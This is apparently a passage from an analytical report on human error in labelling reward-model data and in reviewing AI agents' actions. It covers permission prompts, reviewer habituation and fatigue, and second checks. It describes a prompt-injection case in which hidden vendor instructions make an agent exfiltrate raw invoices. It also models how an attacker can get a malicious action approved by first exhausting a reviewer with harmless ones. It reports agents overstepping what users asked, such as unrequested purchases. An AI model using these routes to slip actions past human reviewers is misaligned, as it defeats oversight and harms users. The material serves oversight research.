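SelectiveRM tends to leave out an example whose label contradicts the labels on similar texts, because such an example is hard to match. Pan and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the training labels in three datasets, then used clean test data to compare SelectiveRM with standard training. With SelectiveRM, the mean squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. SelectiveRM's error on HelpSteer was 0.056 with 5 percent of labels flipped,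 so quadrupling the noise made it only moderately worse. The paper reports standard training only with 20 percent flipped, so it gives little idea of how much SelectiveRM would help at a slip rate of 1 percent.

The filter relies on wrong labels contradicting their neighbours, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern. It can also discard a correct label on an unusual case, because that label contradicts its neighbours too.

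To show how common noise is, they ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels in conflict with a model's predictions, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The 39 percent figure for HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600 examples) measures how often a model would have predicted a different label, not how often people slipped. If people had slipped that often, two annotators who intended the same answer would have agreed only 52 percent of the time, barely above chance. A model's prediction can differ from a correct label for many reasons. One is that HH-RLHF records comparisons, while Pan and colleagues model responses one at a time. A chosen response need only be better than its alternative, so someone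 who looks at one response alone would often guess the wrong label. The two datasets with the highest figures are both built from comparisons, while the other three have ratings of individual responses, so the format probably explains much of the difference.

### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from −3 ("significantly worse") through 0 to +3 ("significantly better"). Instead of reducing each label to a win or a loss, their method learns how large a gap each level stands for. They corrupted some of the labels in one of two ways and then tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons on which guessing scores 50 percent:

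| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The shifts did almost no harm, but they were a weak test. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. The random replacements are closer to slips. Three of the seven levels are on the opposite side, so replacing 25 percent of labels reverses about 11 percent of the preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result at that rate as matching the clean baseline, but accuracy fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent, which means a quarter more errors. That drop could be chance, though, since the scores in the "shifted" column vary by up to four points with no trend. Neither test included the slip most likely to hurt a graded label,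 confusing the two sides of the screen, which turns +3 into −3.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study when flipped labels have little effect on the trained model. They model a task in which examples fall into two groups with opposite right answers, and each group clusters around its own direction in the language model's internal representation. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model's error on new examples stays close to zero for any ε below one half minus a margin, which shrinks as the dataset grows. If the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as before. The proof covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice, but not training that continues until the model fits every label.

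They then trained Llama models on statements that do or do not express some trait, flipping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clusters for the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for the first trait and 5.1 for the second. A smaller model separated both traits less well and tolerated less noise. Robustness to slips therefore depends partly on the model, and it can differ between topics within one dataset. But classifying short statements is much easier than comparing two long answers, so the noise rates at which accuracy began to fall probably don't apply to such comparisons.

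*ROPO* cites a finding that a 10 percent increase in the noise rate can cut DPO's win rate by 30 percent. This is far worse than the formulas for evenly spread slips suggest. Under those formulas, one and a half times as many labels would make up for 10 percent noise.

The sharpest dispute is about training with verifiable rewards, in which no one compares responses. Instead, the model earns a reward when its answer, to a maths problem for example, matches a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for wrong solutions. Some researchers had reported that this hardly matters, and that a model trained only on incorrect answers came within 5 percent of one trained on correct answers.

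Zhu and Kang found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026) that the supposedly incorrect data contained many correct answers, including eight in a first sample of 20. For some problems, the dataset listed only one of several valid answers. For others, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After removing 16.4 percent of the data, they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on three sets of maths tests was 8.5 to 10 percent lower than when it was trained on correct answers. With 10 percent of answers wrong, accuracy was 1.5 percent lower, and the drop grew steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

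Correcting for the noise did not help. One method adjusts rewards for a known noise rate, much as robust DPO adjusts its penalties, and it was given the true rate. With half the answers wrong, this method and four other improved algorithms still did 3.1 to 7.3 percent worse than ordinary training on clean data. The likely reason is that the wrong answers came from the model's own earlier attempts and so were not random. The model already tended to produce them, and it earned 149 percent more reward on them than on the right answers.

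Zhu and Kang found similar losses with human errors. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. Most of these errors are probably mistakes or ambiguities rather than slips, because a wrong key press seldom explains a wrong query. The study therefore offers little evidence about a 1 percent rate of random slips. It does show that a correction designed for random noise can fail completely on errors with a pattern, even when the correction uses the exact error rate.

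### Errors that more labels do not fix

Slips can be more common in one direction than the other. Suppose annotators who prefer the left-hand response click right 3 percent of the time, and those who prefer the right-hand one click left 1 percent of the time. If the tool assigns sides at random, the effect on the reward model is the same as an ordinary slip rate of 2 percent. But if the newer model's response is always on the right, it wins 51 percent of the comparisons in which the two are equally good, which adds 0.04 to its fitted reward gap. Collecting more labels would not remove this small bias.

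Standard corrections do not remove this bias, because they assume a flip is equally likely in both directions. Pan and colleagues tested unequal rates, flipping 10 percent of positive labels and 20 percent of negative ones or the reverse, and SelectiveRM's error barely changed. But those flips depended only on the label, not on which model wrote the text. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) tested a method that trains the language model to reproduce a reward model's scores instead of fitting the labels directly. The method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, so the choice of method can matter more for bias than for random noise.

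Even random slips are a problem for rare topics. Thousands of correct labels on similar questions outweigh a flipped label about an everyday question. But if 500 unusual kinds of dangerous request each appear in a single comparison, a slip rate of 2 percent mislabels about 10 of them, with no correct labels on the same topic to outweigh the errors. The reward model may still get these right by generalising from other dangerous requests. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of the labels at random, accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 89.7 to 87.8 percent, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 80.4 to 61.9 percent. That is encouraging for common, clear-cut refusals, but it is weaker evidence about a rare request that looks harmless, such as a question about combining two particular medicines, because the most similar examples may favour the wrong response.

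A network can also memorise its wrong labels. The ceiling of ln((1 − ε)/ε) applies when many labels cover the same pair or very similar pairs. But most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, and a large network trained for long enough can fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. The plain Bradley–Terry model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. Their seven-level method ranked 282 pairs wrongly, none by more than 2.5 points. Part of this difference may be due to scale, since their method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep all scores closer together. Still, a 20-point error means that the Bradley–Terry model gave the wrong answer a probability of almost 1.

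Confident errors matter because the next stage of training selects for high scores. If the reward model greatly overrates 1 response in 1,000, a user who asks for one response will almost never see an overrated one. A program that generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63 percent chance of generating at least one overrated response, and will probably keep it. Reinforcement learning selects similarly over many rounds, and then makes such responses more common.

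Pan and colleagues tested for this effect by training language models against different reward models and then trying to elicit harmful answers. With standard reward training on noisy labels, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe responses to 72.7 percent of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. SelectiveRM raised that rate to 74.5 percent, and on a second benchmark from 21.7 to 26.8 percent. They attribute the difference to memorised errors. The results fit that explanation, but there was no reward model trained on clean labels for comparison, so SelectiveRM might simply be a better training method.

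A reward model can overrate responses even when no labels are wrong. Lian and colleagues point out that, for video, the Bradley–Terry penalty only requires good samples to score higher than bad ones. It doesn't limit differences among the good ones, so a reward model may give a few of them extreme scores for some superficial feature, which the video generator then learns to imitate. They add pairs of videos that both passed inspection and treat each pair as a tie. The penalty for such a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 2.0 if they are 4 points apart, which discourages extreme scores. Christiano and colleagues instead kept collecting human comparisons while the agent was learning, so that people saw and could mark down whatever it had begun to exploit.

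### The ceiling on test scores

Slips in the test labels limit what anyone can measure. If a reward model picks the response that a careful reader would prefer with probability a, its measured accuracy is

ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

A perfect model therefore scores 1 − ε, or 98 percent with 2 percent slips. A model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 88.4 percent, so slips make little difference well below the 98 percent ceiling. Near the ceiling, they make large relative differences in error rate look small. A model with a measured accuracy of 97.0 percent has a true error rate of 1.04 percent, twice the 0.52 percent of a model measured at 97.5 percent. A score above 98 percent would be a warning sign, because a model can only score that high by luck or by reproducing the annotators' slips.

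Other faults usually lower the ceiling much further. Zhu and Kang tested their database models on a version of the BIRD test set in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of 498 items, or 32.3 percent. If each correction changed which answer counts as right, a perfect model would have scored only 67.7 percent on the original. Disagreement also lowers the ceiling on preference tests, because no model can reliably match a single annotator's choice on pairs where careful annotators split evenly.

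A developer can find most of the slips in a test set by rechecking only the pairs where a strong model disagrees with the label. If the model scores 97 percent on 10,000 comparisons with 2 percent slips, about 200 of its 300 apparent errors are wrong test labels. Rereading those 300 pairs would expose nearly all of the slips, missing only the two or so where the model made the same mistake as the annotator.

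## How often reviewers miss harmful AI actions

The counts from Korean control rooms suggest that a careful reviewer of approval prompts misreads a command or presses the wrong key about 0.3 percent of the time, and forgets a planned check perhaps 1.2 percent of the time. But when researchers planted harmful actions among the requests, people approved between a quarter and almost nine-tenths of the harmful actions, and slips can account for very few of those approvals.

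### Five steps to a refusal

To stop a harmful action, a reviewer has to notice the prompt, read the command, work out its effect, decide against it and press the right key. Slips, lapses and misreadings can make any of these steps fail, but most can also fail for other reasons.

| Step | Slip, lapse or misreading | Other failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the prompt | The reviewer is typing elsewhere and hits Enter just as the prompt appears | The reviewer has told the software to stop asking |
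| Read the command | The reviewer overlooks a space that splits one file path into two | The reviewer approves unread, out of habit |
| Picture the effect | The reviewer forgets for a moment that the folder holds the only copy | The prompt leaves out a fact that the reviewer needs |
| Decide | After a phone call, the reviewer wrongly remembers having checked the backup | The reviewer sees the risk and misjudges it |
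| Press the key | The reviewer means to refuse and presses "allow" | – |

Users often turn off the prompts that ask them to review an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users of its coding agent, Claude Code, have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Even a very careful reader can miss a harmful action if the prompt leaves out necessary information. For example, the "python3 setup.py" prompt in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* doesn't show what the script does.

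The chance of stopping a harmful action is the product of the chances of getting each step right. For illustration, suppose a reviewer reads half of all prompts, understands the effect of 60 percent of the harmful commands among them, and decides to refuse 80 percent of those. Without slips, the reviewer stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 percent of harmful actions. With a slip rate of 0.3 percent, the figure is 23.9 percent. Slips make almost no difference unless the other steps rarely fail.

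### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

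Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points) and 910 approved it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who met the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Most of the 910 who approved probably didn't read the prompt properly or didn't much care what it said. If every tester had read the command, understood it and meant to refuse it, a slip rate of 0.3 percent would have produced about 3 approvals, and even the 4.5 percent estimated earlier for a tired annotator in a hurry would have produced only 47. Missing information doesn't explain the approvals well either, since Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The classifier may have had more context than the testers, but the commands were meant to be obvious.

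The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the idea that people get used to approving. The evidence would be stronger if the vendor had assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did. If not, the late group may have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, because they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. It may also understate the problem, because the testers knew they were being watched and real harmful commands are often less obvious. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Anthropic had an interest in the testers doing badly, because it published the figures to justify making the classifier the default in place of permission prompts. That is no reason to doubt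 the count of 143, but the company chose the commands and the setting.

In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they read, because if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic contrasts the figure with users' responses to plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so they do object when they have a reason to. But they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

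Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This suggests that reviewers miss harmful actions outside the laboratory too, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because users choose their own mode and nobody counted the harmful actions that people refused.

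### Reviewing agents' code for months

Programmers also review agents' finished work, usually as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or send back. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests over seven months. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts:

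| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, they may have approved code to clear a growing backlog, or they may have inspected the code less closely after a run of good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour the third explanation, habituation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

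I would expect the same pattern if the code had improved, however, since good code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

 The longer wait is ambiguous too, because it includes all the time when nobody was looking at the code.

The pull requests did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general, so neither explains the trend. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June. But the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they cannot say whether more bad code got through. The trend was also not universal, and 28 percent of reviewers became less approving. Slips are unlikely to be the cause, since there is no obvious reason experience would make people press the wrong button more often in one direction.

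### Harmful actions that look reasonable

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

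One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3 percent, and spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. The rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the call, so it is debatable whether approving it was an error. Excluding the call, the approval rate is 32 percent.

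The same group refused only about 6 percent of the actions that the task required. Random wrong key presses should affect both kinds of action about equally, so they can explain at most 6 of the 40 percentage points. This check doesn't measure slips caused by a habit of pressing "allow", because that habit wouldn't make reviewers refuse required actions.

In a second group, an automated reviewer let 8 harmless actions through and left people with 10 prompts, including all 7 overreaching ones. This raised the share of prompts that should have been refused from 39 to 70 percent. People still approved 46.1 percent of the overreaching actions, so rarity does not explain these errors. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when they were asked about 199 overreaching actions, they approved 133.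 All three groups reported feeling in control.

Sometimes a harmful action looks reasonable because the approval prompt leaves out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

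Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much the prompt showed:

| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |

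Showing reviewers more information eliminated about two-fifths of the misses. A fourth screen, which rearranged the facts in the full log, lowered the miss rate to 24.2 percent, though that further drop could be chance. Only 20 people used each screen, so these rates are rough. People with the full log still approved about a third of the harmful requests, even though the necessary facts were on the screen and half of all requests were harmful. Most of them presumably failed to connect an earlier step with the current one.

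People can still miss a fault when they have more time and better tools. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it and question the agent. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

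Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Someone who spends nearly six minutes on a piece of code and confidently hands over a faulty version has made a mistake or checked too little, and a better "refuse" button would not have helped them.

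An obvious failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second sample is small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that.

### Why people miss rare targets

Harmful requests were common in most of these experiments but are presumably rare in real use, and people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for targets. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

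Professionals also miss targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

Reviewers miss harmful actions partly because people require stronger evidence for something they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a shift in a person's criterion for deciding. A calculation shows why the shift is tempting. Suppose a command has a feature that is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is 20/21, or 95 percent. If only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the probability is 20/(20 + 999), or about 2 percent, and a reviewer who goes with the likelier answer will approve it. That is a bad policy if a harmful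 approval does more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless refusal. The mistake is then a misjudgement of risk rather than a slip, because the reviewer meant to approve the command.

Attention also drifts when nothing happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images. They concluded that people missed the rarer targets mainly because their minds wandered.

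Some of the misses look like slips. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times get faster at it, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says they may press that key before they finish looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this by letting people correct their previous answer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that this option reduced the effect of target rarity, which suggests some people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key in haste.

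Later research makes it unlikely that most misses are of this kind, which reviewers could correct with an undo button if commands waited a few seconds before running. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn", citing work by Van Wert and colleagues and by Wolfe and colleagues. In one series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

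The 30 percent figure comes from searching images, so it does not apply directly to reading commands. People in a search experiment have nothing else to do, whereas programmers answer prompts in the middle of other work. This may be one reason Anthropic's testers missed far more than 30 percent.

### A year of approvals

Suppose a programmer answers 200 approval prompts on each of 250 working days, and 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 50,000 prompts a year, of which 50 are for dangerous actions. The number that get through depends on the miss rate:

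| Basis for the miss rate | Miss rate | Dangerous actions approved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slips by a careful reviewer | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| The same, plus forgotten checks | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| Rare targets in a laboratory search | 30% | 15 |
| People approving an everyday assistant's actions one by one | 40.3% | 20 |
| Paid testers who met one dangerous command | 86.4% | 43 |

Slips alone would let one dangerous action through every six or seven years. At the testers' miss rate, one would get through almost every week. The 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess, but changing it would scale every row by the same factor, and the testers' rate would still be nearly 300 times the slip rate. Cutting slips from 0.3 to 0.1 percent would prevent one dangerous approval per decade for this programmer.

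But slips add up in a large organisation. If 1,000 programmers work this way, slips account for 150 dangerous approvals a year, even when everyone reads every prompt carefully. Some of the damage will be permanent. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40 percent of the file misuse reports with a known outcome involved losses that the user could not fully recover, though people are probably more likely to report bad losses than small ones.

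### When reviewers set the ceiling

If a company relies on people to catch an agent's errors, their accuracy limits how reliable the whole system can be. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, make this limit explicit in a method for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy. The agent completes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts the cases above some confidence threshold and sends the others to a person. The share of cases that end up right is

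R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They did not have doctors review the cases, and instead assumed that doctors would be right 90 percent of the time (h = 0.9). With a reliability target of 76 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 could keep 70.4 percent of its cases, and it got about 84 percent of those right. If doctors handled the rest, overall accuracy would be 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6 percent.

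GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when working alone, but people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases, compared with 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy (R) is a weighted average of the system's accuracy on the cases it keeps (a) and the reviewers' accuracy on the rest (h), so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. None of the systems was more than 90 percent accurate on the cases it kept, at any threshold. Reviewers were assumed to be 90 percent accurate, so R could be at most 90 percent, which is what sending every case to a person would achieve. If the reviewers' only errors were slips, at a rate of 0.3 percent, the limit would be 99.7 percent.

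The formula also implies that review can do harm. Once an agent is more accurate than its reviewers on the cases in question, each additional case sent to them lowers R.

Since h was an assumption, Chatrath and colleagues calculated how low it could fall before each system missed the target. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers were right 67.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna needed 89.0 percent, so it would miss the target if reviewers were only slightly less accurate than assumed. Checking a medical audit differs from spotting a dangerous command, so the miss rates above cannot simply replace h, but they are a good reason to measure it.

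A constant h also leaves out fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20 percent. If C is 25, the chance is 50 percent at the 50th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. A language model gives each action a risk score, and the actions above a threshold go to the reviewer while the others run. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. If it is too low, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention. The safest setting is in between:

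| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100.

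Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on data from real reviewers. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, and two-thirds of its 125 actions are dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check with real people. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts of a day and 5 percent after that. Over 200 prompts a day, the reviewer catches an average of 8 percent, or 4 of the year's 50 dangerous actions. Now suppose a filter lets the 150 least suspicious actions run each day and sends the reviewer only the other 50. The reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions in that group, which is more than reviewing everything would catch if the filter sends more than about 47 percent of all dangerous actions. Choosing the 50 at random would send 25 percent.

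Turan's conclusion that less review can be safer is therefore plausible, provided that repeated prompts really caused the share of dangerous actions caught to drop from 17 to 5 percent. But the gain is modest. A filter that sends the reviewer 80 percent of the dangerous actions raises the number stopped from 4 to about 7 of 50. The other 43 still run unless the filter can also block actions, because even a fresh reviewer misses 83 percent of what the filter sends.

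## Second raters, second reviewers and shared errors

If one person's answer is unreliable, a company can ask a second person. Suppose two annotators each have a slip rate of 2 percent and slip independently. Both then record the wrong answer on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of pairs. They disagree on another 3.9 percent, which a third annotator can settle. The final label is the majority vote of three people, and it is wrong if at least two of them slip:

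3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.12 percent.

Only the disputed pairs need a third annotator, so this costs about 2.04 labels per pair rather than 3.

For approval prompts, a company can require two people to allow a command before it runs. This cuts the share of harmful actions let through by slips from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. It also raises needless refusals from 2 percent of harmless commands to almost 4 percent, because either reviewer can block a command by pressing the wrong key.

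### Errors with a common cause

The arithmetic above fails if the same thing misleads both people. Suppose the word "not" falls at the end of a line, where readers easily overlook it. If one annotator has missed it, the next is more likely than usual to miss it too. Human reliability analysts call this dependence, and THERP, the nuclear industry's original method, has five levels of it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one formula:

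P(second person errs, given that the first erred) = a + (1 − a)k.

Here k is the second person's usual error probability and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. If both people have the same error rate, a is also the correlation between their errors. Multiplying the result by the first person's error rate gives the share of items on which both err:

| Dependence | a | Second errs after first (ε = 2%) | Both err (ε = 2%) | Both err (ε = 0.3%) |
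|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0009% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6.9% | 0.14% | 0.016% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 16% | 0.32% | 0.044% |
| High | 1/2 | 51% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2% | 0.3% |

Dependence between annotators matters most when errors are rare. At a slip rate of 0.3 percent, a second annotator would cut errors 333-fold if independent, but only 19-fold with low dependence. Dependence also reduces the benefit of a third annotator. At a slip rate of 2 percent and low dependence, the majority of three is wrong on 0.14 to 0.41 percent of pairs, depending on how often all three slip together.

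The levels are conventions. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

Their own attempt to measure dependence is preliminary. From errors that students made while starting up a simulated reactor, they estimated the dependence, a, between actions in eight pairs at 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. A pair with no such trials would have given an estimate of zero, but the list includes none, so it is skewed towards high values. The estimates also assume that a student with no earlier failure would get the later action wrong only 1 time in 1,000. In one case, one of the three students who failed an earlier action also failed a later one, which gives 33 percent. If students failed that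 later action a quarter of the time anyway, the estimate would drop to 11 percent. The data also cover errors by one person on two tasks, which may be linked more or less closely than errors by two people on one task.

Guidance on where to expect dependence is better than guidance on how much to expect. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell nuclear analysts to ask whether two actions involve the same systems, location, people or procedures, and whether they are close together in time. Two annotators at the same vendor typically share instructions, training and a labelling tool. Two reviewers of an approval prompt read the same line of text, and if that line omits the reason to refuse, adding reviewers does not help.

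### What second checks catch

In the Korean control-room data, Park and colleagues also counted how often the operator who made an error (self-checking) or a colleague (peer-checking) corrected it. The full-crew figures combine the two. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the figures for licensed operators working alone on the two simplified simulators, where only self-checking was possible.

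| Activity | Errors corrected, analogue control rooms | Errors corrected, digital control rooms | Errors corrected, operators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 1 | No errors |
| Planning and giving instructions | 23 of 83 (28%) | 40 of 146 (27%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |

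In the digital control rooms, crews corrected 65 of 251 errors, or about a quarter. They corrected the largest share when gathering information, the activity closest to reading a response or a command. That activity had only 27 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from about 37 to 72 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the large shared display helped, because it lets operators see the same information easily.

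The figure for carrying out actions is low even though people usually notice their own slips quickly. Most of these crews' errors on simple controls were omissions, and a valve that nobody has closed looks the same as it did before. Park and colleagues also attribute the low figure to the extra work of finding the right window on a digital workstation.

Self-checking alone corrected few errors. Licensed operators corrected 15 of their 79 errors, and students only 6 of 150. People who noticed an error began correcting it within a couple of seconds. Otherwise, they corrected it only if the procedure later brought them back to the same task or a related one, which a labelling tool normally doesn't do. One established nuclear method multiplies the error probability by 0.1 for a self-review, which implies that people catch 90 percent of their own errors, and by 0.5 for an extra crew member. Park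 and colleagues say these multipliers may need adjusting, and on their data the 0.1 looks far too low.

A formal second check should work better than relying on crew members, who have their own work to do. Researchers who write systematic reviews often use one when they copy results out of published trials. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted data from ten drug trials or ten trials of other treatments, then switched, and a round of double-checking followed. The share of studies with errors fell from 64.65 to 44.88 percent for drug trials and from 59.90 to 39.54 percent for the others. The experiment randomised students between types of trial, not between single and double checking, so the fall comes from a before-and-after comparison.

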